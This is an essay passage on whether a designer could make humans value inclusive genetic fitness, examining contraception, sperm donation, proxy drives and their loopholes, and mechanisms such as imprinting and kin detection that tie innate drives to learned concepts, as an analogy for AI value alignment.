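The evidence that superstimuli reduce reproduction is weaker in humans. Food is the best-studied case. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital and eat ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for another two. People could eat as much as they liked, and they ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. Hall's team had matched the two diets for sugar, fat and salt, so the extra eating can't be explained simply by larger amounts of the tastes that evolution made rewarding. Obesity can reduce fertility, but much of the harm from overeating comes after people have had their children, so the loss of descendants is probably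 small.

Pornography looks like the closest human parallel to the beer bottle, because it supplies sexual cues with no possible mate. Its effect on births is much harder to establish. A couple who already use a contraceptive implant have about the same number of children whether they have sex twice a week or never, so replacing some of that sex with pornography can do little to reduce births. Pets are also a doubtful example of a superstimulus that lowers births, since many households have both a dog and children.

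### Breeding out sterile sex

Barnett's god, who has unlimited force but only human intelligence, tries to repair the sex drive by selection. His first plan is to genetically punish people for having sex that they know will not lead to offspring. Barnett points out that contraception already does this, because having no offspring is the genetic punishment. The god could go further and make anyone who used a condom permanently infertile. This would deter people who wanted children later, but others would see it as a benefit, since some men already pay for vasectomies.

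Over many generations, the punishment would change the population. Shoshannah Tekofsky argued in a comment under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that the change has already begun. She wrote that birth control creates a new selection pressure, and that in a few generations the only people alive will be descendants of those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive. "A few generations" seems too fast. If 1% of people had a heritable trait that gave them 10% more children than everyone else, and always passed it on, it would take 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, for half the population to have it, and the pill has existed for less than 70 years.

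The bigger difficulty is that selection favours any trait that led people's ancestors to have children while others were using contraception. That trait could be a strong wish for a baby, disgust at contraceptives, or forgetfulness. According to the FDA's chart, 7 in 100 women on the pill become pregnant in the first year of ordinary use, including those who miss pills. Selection favours a forgetful woman who has four accidental children as much as a woman who planned four because she cares about her genes. The god can't tell them apart by counting children, and there are many more ways to be forgetful, squeamish or fond of babies than to value inclusive genetic fitness.

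Another commenter, tailcalled, expected selection to eventually produce people who optimise directly for fitness, though he agreed that such people are a small minority today. This could happen if general concern for fitness kept outcompeting every narrower motive. But a narrower motive fails only when circumstances separate it from reproduction, and selection then favours whatever works under the new conditions.

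### Breeding a sense for conception

Barnett's more elaborate plan assumes that the brain lacks the right cue. When two people are about to have sex, the god asks them whether it will lead to offspring. He clones some who answer correctly and kills some who answer wrongly. This would soon make people too frightened to have sex, so he uses time travel to ask the question without leaving them afraid. After many generations, people have evolved a sense of whether sex will produce a child.

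The god then starts to select on behaviour. He kills some of the people who have sex that produces no offspring, and clones some of those whose sex does. Eventually their descendants want sex only when their new sense detects that it is fertile.

This is a much better proxy than ordinary desire. A couple with a contraceptive implant would feel no desire for each other, and the 10,000 rewarded acts in the table's third row would fall to almost none. The superintelligent designer might get the same result by writing the genome directly, without killing anyone. It could also try to copy what the god's breeding would actually have produced, probably a detector for things like ovulation, a partner's health and the hormonal effects of known contraceptives.

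A couple could easily satisfy the new sense without having a child by using emergency contraception. According to the FDA's chart, levonorgestrel taken within three days of unprotected sex prevents pregnancy in 7 out of every 8 women who would otherwise have conceived. The couple could have sex that is fertile by every sign their bodies can detect, enjoy it fully, and go to the pharmacy in the morning. To prevent this, the sense would have to respond to people's beliefs and intentions, including what they plan to do the next day, and such a sense is far harder for a genome to build than a hormone detector.

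The couple could also have the baby and neglect it. The god selected people for wanting sex that leads to offspring, and that desire is satisfied once the sex is over. Barnett thinks such breeding would most likely instil separate drives: to have a lot of reproductive sex, to dislike any other kind, and perhaps to care about siblings about as much as children and somewhat less about cousins. This is closer to the designer's specification than any other design in this family. But an infertile woman of this kind would have no motive for sex, and her only reason to help her brother raise his children would be whatever fondness the god had separately bred into her.

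### Could small families be good for fitness?

All of this assumes that modern people have fewer descendants than they could. In societies where couples make no deliberate effort to limit births, women average about six. The world average is about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. UN DESA's *The new landscape of fertility and family planning* (2025) estimates that a population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 to replace itself. According to the report, population can decline rapidly where fertility stays below 1.4 for decades.

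Low fertility does not always mean low fitness, as the mother of ten hungry children showed. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace notes that a "Darwinian demon" breeding at the maximum rate would fail in the real world. Some researchers therefore proposed that small modern families are adaptive. On this view, parents with only two children can educate them well and leave them money. Those children are then richer and can afford more children of their own, so the family ends up with more descendants.

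In 1986 Daniel Vining gave an early reason to doubt this idea when he pointed out that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children. If people were using wealth to increase their fitness, the rich should have the largest families. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit Vining with drawing evolutionary biologists to the question.

Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Observed Fertility Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995). They interviewed a representative sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993 to find out whether men with moderate numbers of children had more grandchildren than men with many. As the theory predicted, children from large families got less education and earned less, but men with more children still had more grandchildren. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) later explained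 small families by the growing importance of education for wages, lower mortality, and consumer goods that compete with children for money.

An advantage in wealth might increase reproduction only after the grandchildren's generation. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed the descendants of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. People who had few children had descendants who were more successful socioeconomically across four generations, and the benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. But neither wealth nor a small family made the descendants reproduce more. People with small families had fewer long-term descendants in total, as the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports.

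Neither team assigned family sizes at random, so people who had many children may have differed in other ways that also raised their number of grandchildren. The Swedish families also lived through a century of peace and growing wealth. In a famine or a war, a small, wealthy family line might survive where a larger, poorer one would die out. Even so, both teams looked for a reproductive benefit from small families in places where they had a fair chance of finding one, and neither did.

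In another comment under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Rob Bensinger wrote that someone who valued fitness would seriously consider having many poor children, and be strongly tempted to, if that gave them more descendants than having a few rich ones. Most parents would be appalled by the idea. They want their children to be happy and successful, which is what the Swedish parents who had small families got.

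*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that contraception is a poor example of people abandoning what evolution selected them for. It notes that people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before the pill. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this account, selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and they still use it. They also want sex, children and the care of children each for its own sake, so they still have a reason to reproduce when sex no longer leads to pregnancy.

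This fairly corrects the idea that only lust ever led people to have babies. It also explains why most people who use contraception go on to have children. But a way of deciding how many children to have is still a proxy for fitness, even if it once suited foragers and farmers. In Sweden, it led people to choose family sizes that improved their grandchildren's careers but reduced their own number of descendants.

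## Drives aimed at offspring themselves: donating eggs and sperm, counting descendants

Sex drive, disgust and fondness for babies all respond to cues that usually come with a child. The designer could instead tie the reward to the offspring themselves, so that sex with contraception would not satisfy the drive. It might give people an urge to donate eggs or sperm, a pleasure that grows with the number of descendants they know about, a wish for surviving grandchildren, or care for relatives in proportion to relatedness. Getting a genome to build a brain that recognises a clinic or a grandchild is a separate problem. Even if the designer solved it, would people with these drives behave as though they valued fitness?

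### An urge to donate eggs or sperm

A sperm donor can father fifty children while other families raise them, which is why donation ranked far ahead of the childless man's other three plans. People who valued fitness would pay to donate. *A lot of people want kids*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that sperm and egg banks instead have to pay their donors.

Whyte, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes*, asked 1,035 adults living in Australia whether they had donated eggs or sperm, and why or why not. Eight had donated. The researchers sorted the written answers of the other 1,027 into themes, and many answers fit more than one.

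| Reason for not having donated | Women (681) | Men (346) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing under some condition, or in principle | 70.0% | 61.8% |
| – own family, fertility or the procedure comes first | 33.5% | 12.1% |
| – lacks information | 22.5% | 26.9% |
| – wants control over the recipient or the outcome | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| – prefers to donate to family or close friends | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Had never considered it | 37.4% | 34.1% |
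| A barrier, such as ineligibility, morality, custom or religion | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Refuses outright | 11.2% | 15.0% |

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook, and the participants' average age was 28, so the percentages may not hold for Australians in general. Still, more than a third of the participants had never considered donating. Someone who valued fitness above all else would have looked into donating as soon as they heard it was possible.

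Women have better reasons than men to hesitate about donating. Donating eggs takes about two weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, and some of the women feared it would harm their fertility. A woman who valued fitness might well decide to have her own children first. Men risk very little by donating, yet only six of the 352 men in the survey had done it.

Whyte and colleagues call one group of answers "kin selection and inclusive fitness". The people who gave these answers disliked the idea of giving eggs or sperm to strangers, but many would give them to relatives or close friends. A 19-year-old woman was uncomfortable with "having a stranger walking around with my genetic code". The label fits badly because, under the designer's specification, a child counts fully no matter who raises it. Someone who valued fitness would be delighted to have a genetic child, even one who was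 a stranger to her. Another woman felt that she should be a parent to any child born from her eggs. Her wish to look after her children would stop her from having more through donation.

An inborn urge to donate could override all of these reasons. The brain would have to register that a clinic had taken a sample, and people would presumably donate as often as clinics let them. But donating would satisfy the urge whatever happened to the sample afterwards. A man with a vasectomy could satisfy it every week with samples that contained no sperm. A business could collect samples and throw them away, and its customers could be satisfied even if they knew this, just as couples enjoy sex that they know can't lead to pregnancy.

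Demand limits how many children the urge to donate could produce, even if every clinic were honest. Suppose a country's clinics produce 10,000 children a year from donated sperm, because that is how many the recipients want. If 200 men donate, they father an average of 50 children each. If a million men donate, they father one child for every hundred men. With that many donors, a man who valued fitness would help his sister instead, but the urge would still drive a man to donate.

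The designer could fix the urge to donate by delaying the satisfaction until a recipient gives birth. But the donor isn't there to see the birth, so his satisfaction would depend on what the clinic tells him.

### Pleasure in the number of known descendants

Suppose the designer replaces the drive to donate with a pleasure in having descendants, which grows with their number. People could then raise children themselves, donate eggs or sperm, or do both, whichever added more descendants. This would be an improvement because people would use their intelligence to find new ways of having descendants. But the pleasure would depend on how many descendants they believe they have.

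A man's belief about how many descendants he has can change while the actual number stays the same. If he learned from a DNA test that he had a grown-up daughter, he would be as pleased as if he had just fathered her, and a donor whose clinic never reports back would get no pleasure from fifty real children. A man who suspected that one of his sons was another man's would have a reason not to find out. He might also prefer a genealogist who tends to find more relatives than others do, and he wouldn't need to forge anything himself as long as he didn't ask too many questions.

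Someone who valued the descendants themselves would want a DNA test even if it might lower his count of them, because a mistaken count would lead him to plan badly. The designer could try to instill this desire for accuracy by making people take pleasure only in descendants they had carefully checked. But people would then take pleasure in whatever passed the check, and they would still have a motive to make it easy to pass.

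Neglect is a simpler problem. If each birth adds to the pleasure, parents can have ten children and do little to keep them alive. The designer could count only children who grow up, but the reward would then arrive about twenty years after the decision to have a child. So much else would have happened in between that the reward could teach people very little. They would have to care in advance about having a grown-up child, and plan for it.

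### A wish for surviving grandchildren

A wish for surviving grandchildren would lead people to plan this way, because they would need children who survive, find partners and want families of their own, and neglect would make that less likely. Our ancestors could also understand this wish long before anyone had heard of genes, because it requires only a belief that certain people exist and are one's children's children.

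A desire for surviving grandchildren can still diverge from genetic fitness. Adopted grandchildren would probably satisfy it if they joined the family as babies. *A lot of people want kids* describes a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, making the person immune to every illness without changing their personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled if their children had it. Grandparents with this desire would be thrilled too, because their grandchildren would be more likely to survive. Whether the treatment reduces fitness depends on whether the designer counts DNA molecules or the information in them, but the grandparents wouldn't ask whether the new machinery stored their gene variants.

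A drive to count descendants for only two generations can also leave people with fewer descendants later. Suppose a couple can have either eight grandchildren who will each have one child, or six who will each have two. They would choose the eight and end up with 8 great-grandchildren instead of 12. The designer could make them count great-grandchildren too, but the same problem can arise one generation later. Most people die before they could count any further, so they would soon have to care about descendants they only expect to have.

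The error may be small in ordinary conditions. The Swedish families who had few children also had fewer descendants several generations later, so a count of grandchildren would have been a rough guide to fitness. People who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would probably have much higher fitness than people do now. But that desire would still give an infertile woman no reason to help her brother.

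### Care for relatives in proportion to relatedness

The last design makes people care most about their children and full siblings, half as much about nieces and nephews, and a quarter as much about first cousins. This requires the brain to form beliefs about who is related and roughly how closely. People would still share money and food with their families, but in closer proportion to relatedness.

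If the brain identified siblings by whether they grew up together, an adopted brother could receive the same care as a genetic one. The designer could try to fix this by making people trust a DNA test more than a shared childhood. A bigger problem with relying on relatedness is that Hamilton's calculation also depends on how many more children the relative will have. A woman's 80-year-old father is as closely related to her as her child is, but he will probably have no more children. Suppose she can save either him or a 20-year-old niece who would go on to have two children. Ignoring any help he might give in raising grandchildren, saving him adds ½ × 0 = 0 to her inclusive fitness, and saving the niece adds ¼ × 2 = ½. But if she cares in proportion to relatedness alone, she will save her father.

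Care also makes people want their relatives to be happy, so a loving sister accepts that her brother doesn't want children. If she valued inclusive fitness instead, she would press him to become a sperm donor, since 50 more children of his would count for as much as 25 of her own. The designer could fix this by making people value their relatives' additional children instead of the relatives themselves. But people would then have to count those children, which brings back the problems of false records, neglect and how many generations to include.

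### Do the patches approach fitness?

| Design | What the brain must detect or believe | How people can satisfy it without raising fitness | Patch | What gets round the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge to donate | A clinic has taken a sample | Clinics that discard samples; samples without sperm | Reward births | False reports of births |
| Pleasure in known descendants | The number of descendants | False records; neglected children | Count only verified children who grow up | Easy checks; grown children who never reproduce |
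| Wish for surviving grandchildren | Grandchildren are alive | Adopted grandchildren; grandchildren who never reproduce | Require a genetic link and count more generations | A plan that does well only up to the last generation counted |
| Care by relatedness | Who is related, and how closely | Devotion to relatives who will have no more children | Value relatives' additional children | False records and neglect, as with one's own descendants |

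The patches do improve the target. Births are better than samples, grown children are better than births, and grandchildren are better still. Counting one generation further each time would bring people closer to reproductive value, Ronald Fisher's 1930 measure of an individual's expected contribution to the distant future of a population. As long as conditions stay fairly steady, plans that lead to more grandchildren will usually lead to more later descendants, so each extra generation corrects a smaller error.

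The later patches depend on things people can't sense directly. People can feel a sample leave the body and see a baby, but they have to be told about a donor child's birth, and they can only predict their great-great-grandchildren. By the last patch, they must value their expected number of descendants, weighted by relatedness and adjusted for false information and changed circumstances. This is the designer's original specification, and it requires a brain that has the concept of inclusive genetic fitness.

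If the designer stops earlier, it has a list of drives, each with exceptions for the ways it foresaw that people could satisfy the drive without raising their fitness. A superintelligence could foresee a great many of these, but people will be inventive. An exception for discarded samples doesn't cover forged birth reports, because the two have little in common except their effect on fitness. Adding exceptions therefore only lengthens the list. The designer brings people closer to valuing fitness itself by widening what they count and predict.

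### How strongly should each extra descendant count?

Even if people could count their descendants perfectly, the designer would still have to decide how the reward should grow with the count. Suppose the first child gives a parent 5 units of satisfaction and each further child gives half as much as the one before, so the total can never exceed 10. If the parent also loses 2 units per child through less sleep, money and free time, he will stop at two children, because a third would add only 1.25, and spend the rest of his life on other things, such as music or reading.

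If every child gives him 5 units of satisfaction, he continues until another child would take away more than 5. By then he will have given up most of the things he would otherwise enjoy. The difference is even greater for donation, where a child might take away only 0.1 units. The man whose satisfaction levels off stops after six donor children, while the man who gets 5 units from every child never stops. The first man is also more cautious. He prefers two children for certain, worth 7.5 units, to an even chance of ten or none, worth just under 5, although the gamble gives an average of five children.

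Most people seem to resemble the first man. In an online exchange about why evolution hadn't just made people want grandchildren, one participant suggested that it had to some degree, though wanting surviving grandchildren would still be a proxy for fitness. Another mostly disagreed, saying that picturing a couple of grandchildren felt perhaps a little nicer than picturing none, but that picturing a hundred felt worse, partly because of a love of calm and comfort. The second participant thought that replacing all these motives with a drive to maximize the number of grandchildren would produce a fitter person, especially today.

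This is one person's introspection, and it doesn't show that the wish for grandchildren itself weakens beyond some number. The wish may level off while the imagined noise keeps rising. People may also picture a hundred grandchildren as a crowded house, when most of them would live elsewhere. The designer would need to make people care about the number even when they find the imagined scene unpleasant.

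The designer could not make people value the number of their descendants through pleasure alone. Neurons can fire only so fast, so a person with a thousand descendants can't feel a thousand times as pleased as a person with one. Preferences have no such limit, so someone can choose 1,001 descendants over 1,000 without feeling any difference, just as an accountant chooses £1,001 over £1,000. The designer therefore has to make people choose based on the number, whatever they feel.

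A reward that keeps growing with each descendant also makes false records more tempting. A parent of two whose satisfaction levels off can gain at most 2.5 units from such records, however many descendants they list. If each descendant instead adds 5 units, a record of a million imaginary descendants gives more satisfaction than any real family. A designer that makes the drive strong enough to displace everything else must therefore also ensure that people want the descendants themselves and would reject a false record of them.

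### What prolific donors did and what they said they wanted

Some men have already had so many children that they seem to resemble the humans the designer wants to make. Jonathan Jacob Meijer, a Dutch musician, fathered at least 550 children in the Netherlands and abroad as a sperm donor from 2007 onwards. Dutch guidelines limit each donor to 25. The Dutch gynaecologists' association blacklisted him in 2017 after learning that he had about 100 children, but he kept donating abroad and through the internet. In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating to new parents or pay €100,000 for each violation. The court found that he had deliberately misled parents about how many children he had, and that the children now had hundreds of half-siblings without having chosen it. His lawyer told the court that he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise conceive.

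A determined donor can easily get around such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017) explains that enforcing them would require a central database covering every sperm bank. The database would miss private arrangements, and donors could still go abroad.

Fertility doctors have had even better opportunities to father many children. Donald Cline, who practiced in Indianapolis, secretly used his own sperm on patients in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have linked him to more than 90 children. Indiana had no law against this at the time, but in 2017 he pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for lying to investigators and received a suspended sentence. He had told some of his children that he used his own sperm when he had no other donor, and that he was helping women who badly wanted a baby. Jan Karbaat ran a clinic near Rotterdam.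 DNA tests in 2019, two years after his death, showed that he had fathered at least 49 of his patients' children. One woman who had met him recalled him saying that he was healthy and intelligent and could share some of his genes with the world.

Karbaat's reported remark comes closest to a genetic motive, but it is second-hand, and pride in one's own qualities is different from valuing inclusive fitness. Cline and Meijer both spoke of helping, which is what people expect donors to say. A sociologist writing for the British Sociological Association reports that every donor she has interviewed said helping others to have a family was an important motive, but that this is very much the expected answer in Britain, where payments are small and donors must agree to be identifiable. *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin*, a survey of 555 students in Austria, gives some evidence of other motives.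 Students willing to donate put more weight on passing on their genes and on their own self-worth, and less on altruism, than those who were unsure.

The same behaviour can also serve different aims. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* considers donation as a charity that might raise the intelligence of the next generation. A donor with that aim should step aside for a cleverer man, but one who valued his own fitness would try to keep the other man out. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try to spread their genes mainly enjoy beating the competition. Such people might compete over DNA-free children instead if those became common.

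We can learn more about the doctors' motives from what they didn't do than from their explanations. The writer Gwern pointed out that none of the doctors he had read about had lobbied to be their colleagues' only donor, or appeared to have spent any money on having more offspring. A successful doctor could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies from his savings. These men knew more about assisted reproduction than almost anyone, so ignorance can't explain this. They probably took an opportunity that came with the job, for reasons that nobody can now establish.

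### Do some people already maximise fitness?

Gwern was replying to Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, which argued that a minority of people already have the goal of maximizing their genetic fitness. In her account, they consider the quality and number of their future children in every major decision. Some choose partners purely for health and parenting, or turn down careers that would leave no room for a family. Tekofsky expected such people to become the majority as the pursuit of sex and status stopped producing children. She withdrew the claim after the discussion because she decided she had used "optimizer" too loosely.

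Part of the dispute was about how effectively someone must pursue reproduction to count as caring only about it. A person of ordinary intelligence could have that motive and still miss the best strategy. As a fair test, one commenter proposed telling such a man that donating sperm would produce far more babies than having unprotected sex with someone new every night. If he immediately gives up sex to save his sperm for the clinic, his motivation is flawless, even if his planning was poor. The commenter doubted that any of the men who supposedly maximise their number of children would agree to this for life.

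The same commenter said that a capable man with this goal might work hard to meet or fake every criterion for sperm donors, and donate under a dozen identities with different ancestries so that more women would choose him. He might also try to break into laboratories and replace other men's sperm with his own. Meijer's lies to parents and his move to foreign clinics resemble the start of this list. Tekofsky's examples do not, because somebody who turns down a career for a family of five has shown only that they want a family more than the career.

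*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* makes a better case that people want offspring and not just the pleasures that lead to them. Many couples go through IVF, which replaces sex with injections and expense. This refutes the idea that people want only sex. But some women go through IVF with another woman's egg, and then love a child who inherited none of their gene variants. They want a child even without the genetic link that the designer wants people to care about.

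Other people in the debate said they would make large sacrifices for children, but with conditions. One father wrote that he would consider giving up his enjoyment of everything he sees in return for ten more children, provided they were with his present wife, the births were painless, and there was enough money to give every child a good start. Someone who valued only fitness would accept a different mother and would care about money only as far as it increased the number of descendants.

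Tekofsky's account of her own experience is harder to dismiss. During her first pregnancy she began to feel part of an organism that spans generations, and her own survival came to feel less important than her bloodline's. She described the change as disorienting. A commenter accepted that the change was real but argued that it counted against her claim. If she had valued inclusive fitness all along, she would already have felt this way about her cousins, only less strongly, and pregnancy would not have produced the feeling. Under the designer's specification, a baby her cousin had because of her help would have mattered to her for the same reason as her own baby, but an eighth as much.

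## Linking an innate drive to an idea the brain must learn

Each patch to a drive for offspring moved the design closer to a brain that already has the concept of inclusive genetic fitness. But a person's genome is complete at conception, several years before the child works out what a cousin is and even longer before the child learns about genes. The idea of a cousin is also a different pattern of neural connections in each child, because brains and families differ. The designer therefore has to create an innate mechanism that will locate each person's idea of fitness and make them care about it.

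Even if humans were born with the concept of genetic fitness, the designer would still have to link it to ideas they learn. A man learns about his daughter, fertility clinics and famines from experience, and he would have to apply the concept to all of them. If his inborn concept of offspring had no link to his learned idea of his daughter, it would give him no reason to feed her.

### Turner's case against a fixed address

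Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a reasonably human concept of a tree. Before training, they can't write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because they don't know where or how the network will encode the concept.

Turner argues that the genome faces the same obstacle. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, does much of the learning and probably starts with random connections. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. So genes can't specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. He infers the same for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, and who has higher status.

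Unlike learned ideas, sensory signals arrive along nerves in predictable places, so genes could build a circuit that takes input from the eye, responds to cute faces and releases reward. Turner therefore expects the genome to specify fairly simple machinery, such as learning rules and sensory rewards, from which human values develop.

If concepts form in the same relative positions in every brain, a circuit could find one by checking the usual place. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently, so this circuit would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. A commenter replied that a different physical layout might not affect such a circuit.

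Reading gives a better reason to doubt Turner on this point. Writing is too recent for genes to have evolved for it, but literate people recognise written words with nearly the same small patch of cortex. In *A Ventral Visual Stream Reading Center Independent of Visual Experience*, Reich and colleagues (2011) found that this patch is also active when people blind from birth read Braille. So the brain can represent an idea that comes entirely from culture in a predictable region. But a region contains a vast number of neurons, and a circuit connected to the whole patch would respond to every written word, whatever its meaning.

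Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he estimated about an 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3%. These figures are all about what evolution did, but the designer can write any genome, so what is possible matters more to it. Turner agreed in the comments that some possible genomes, perhaps extremely complicated ones, would build circuits that respond to an abstract concept such as death.

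### Miller's reply

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* that gene variants build slightly different brains and the variants whose brains work better spread, so a genome never has to search a finished brain for anything. He thought Turner's argument would also imply that genes can't build a spine or a retina. He added that people can't imagine how genes produce a hand either, so being unable to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death proves nothing.

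A spine is a poor comparison because nearly every embryo grows much the same spine in much the same surroundings, while a child's idea of death depends on what the child sees and hears. Fear of death in the abstract, unlike the blink reflex, is not present at birth.

Turner agreed that selection makes animals good at avoiding death, but he used an invented example to illustrate a possible limit. Suppose adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent with no distinctive look or feel is deadly. Selection might be unable to give frogs an inborn aversion to the undercurrent, and could at best make them avoid some visible condition that usually accompanies it. A biologist would see frogs well adapted to many other dangers and never notice the missing aversion.

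Miller is right that genes can reliably produce something even when nobody could specify its location in advance. But natural selection produces such genes by keeping variants that already exist, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has ever been born with genes for valuing inclusive fitness. His argument therefore does not show that a genetic recipe for it exists, so the designer has to plan one.

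The designer can predict how a brain will develop from a given genome and upbringing, but the same pointer has to work in a farmer's daughter, an orphan and a blind child. Turner's argument is a good reason not to rely on a fixed location in the brain, so the pointer should identify the concept by what activates it, wherever it forms. Animals and people have several mechanisms that do something like this.

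### Imprinting

A newly hatched chick has to learn which hen is its mother. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn hatched chicks in the dark and then let them choose between a stuffed hen and a red box. Chicks that had seen neither object before came to prefer the hen. Jumbling the hen's body parts made little difference as long as the head and neck stayed intact.

In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) showed moving points of light to newly hatched chicks. The chicks preferred points that moved like the joints of a walking hen to points that moved at random, but they liked points that moved like a walking cat just as much as the hen-like ones.

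Horn's group also found that damage to a small region of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to recognise a particular object but left their preference for hen-like shapes intact. So imprinting has at least two parts. An innate detector first draws the chick towards anything roughly like a hen. A learning system then memorises that object in detail, and the chick follows it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, puts the critical period for imprinting in goslings at 13 to 16 hours after hatching.

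The innate detector only has to pick the mother out from the other things near a nest that day. When she is missing, young birds imprint on people, boots or boxes. A commenter on Turner's post called this general method "proxy matching", in which an innate cue picks out the right thing early on and the learned concept then takes over.

### Recognising brothers and sisters

People have reason to recognise their siblings, both to help them and to avoid having children with them. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for the cues people use to do this. They surveyed about 600 people about their siblings, including how many favours they had recently done for them, whether they would donate a kidney to them, and how disgusting they would find sex with them.

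One possible cue is seeing one's mother care for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is hers. Only older siblings can have this cue, because younger ones weren't born yet. The other is the number of years that two children live in the same home. Years of living together made little difference to the answers of people who had seen their mother care for a sibling as a baby, but among those who had not, more years went with more generosity and stronger disgust. We would expect this pattern if the brain used the better cue when it was available and the weaker one otherwise.

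The study relied on self-reports, and siblings who live together longer also have more time to become friends. But friendship doesn't easily explain why the years lived together stopped mattering for older siblings, or why more years together went with more sexual disgust.

The errors are well documented. In many Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children of the same age grew up together in a children's house. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people raised this way and found only 14 within a peer group, none between people who had spent all of their first six years together. Some Taiwanese families used to adopt an infant girl and raise her as their son's future wife. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults. Siblings separated in infancy can make the opposite mistake and respond to each other as unrelated, since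 they had neither cue.

Lieberman and colleagues found that living together also affected feelings towards step-siblings and adopted siblings, even though participants knew they weren't related. This is a serious limitation for the designer, because the mechanism attaches feelings to a familiar person, and learning the truth about that person's genes does little to change those feelings. People who valued fitness would need their feelings, or at least their choices, to depend on who they were actually related to.

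### Sexual attraction

The AI researcher Beren Millidge considers sexual desire an impressive example of a drive toward something a person has not yet experienced. Hunger works from birth, but sexual desire usually appears around puberty, after a decade of learning that genes could not control. Teenagers commonly want sex before they have had any, so they can't have learned the desire by finding sex rewarding. Millidge points out that much of puberty depends on hormones, which spread through the whole body and can't rewire individual neural connections. He infers that the drive must be fairly simple to specify.

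An experiment on sheep and goats shows how such a delay can work. Kendrick and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn kids. As adults, the males preferred to mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after living only with their own species for three years. The females' preferences were much easier to reverse. So a male learns in infancy what a female looks like, and his sex drive, which starts much later, relies on what he learned.

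In humans, the drive also responds to pictures, drawings and fetish objects. Millidge also counts homosexuality and asexuality as exceptions, only because they don't lead to conception, and estimates that the drive is directed at the opposite sex in over 95% of people. Commenters disagreed about whether some of these exceptions could raise inclusive fitness by leading people to help their relatives. By Hamilton's rule, that help would have to produce two extra nieces or nephews for each child forgone.

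Sexual desire is good evidence that an innate drive can start late and still attach to the right object. It is weaker evidence that a drive can attach to an abstract idea, because genes may only make the adolescent brain respond to bodies, voices and smells, while adolescents learn the idea of sex from films and friends.

| Mechanism | Innate cue | What the brain learns | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
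| Imprinting | A head and neck; the movement of a walking animal | The appearance of one individual | Following people, boots or boxes |
| Sibling recognition | Mother caring for a newborn; years of living together | Which people to treat as siblings | Aversion between unrelated children raised together; none between siblings raised apart |
| Sexual attraction | Probably features of bodies, voices and smells | Whom to desire, partly from early life | In sheep and goats, the foster mother's species; in humans, pictures and objects |

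Turner replies to such examples that genes already have access to sensory signals, so imprinting doesn't show that they can specify an abstract concept. The objection is fair, because a hen has a visible head and neck, but nothing a child can see or smell reliably accompanies an increase in inclusive fitness.

### How an innate circuit could train a detector

Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that could link innate drives to ideas the brain must learn. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies the circuits of the steering subsystem, which contains the innate drives. But the ideas that should trigger those drives form in the learning subsystem, without labels. Byrnes calls the difficulty of connecting the drives to the ideas the "symbol grounding problem".

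Byrnes's example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is the fear of spiders. A circuit in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes and makes a person jittery. A second component, which he calls a "short-term predictor", receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to predict this reaction. After a few encounters, it responds to the word "spider", to cobwebs, and to one corner of the basement. The brainstem then reacts to the prediction itself, so the person shudders when somebody says there is a spider behind him.

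A standard learning rule shows why the genome doesn't need to specify which neurons represent spiders:

change in connection = learning rate × activity of the idea × (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

Suppose the connection from the idea of a spider starts at 0.2, the learning rate is one half, and both the idea's activity and the actual reaction are 1. The prediction is 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and the connection grows by 0.4 to 0.6. At the next encounter the error is 0.4, and the connection grows to 0.8. An idea that is inactive during these encounters has an activity of 0, so its connection doesn't change. The genome only has to build the predictor, its learning rule and the circuit that supplies the actual reaction.

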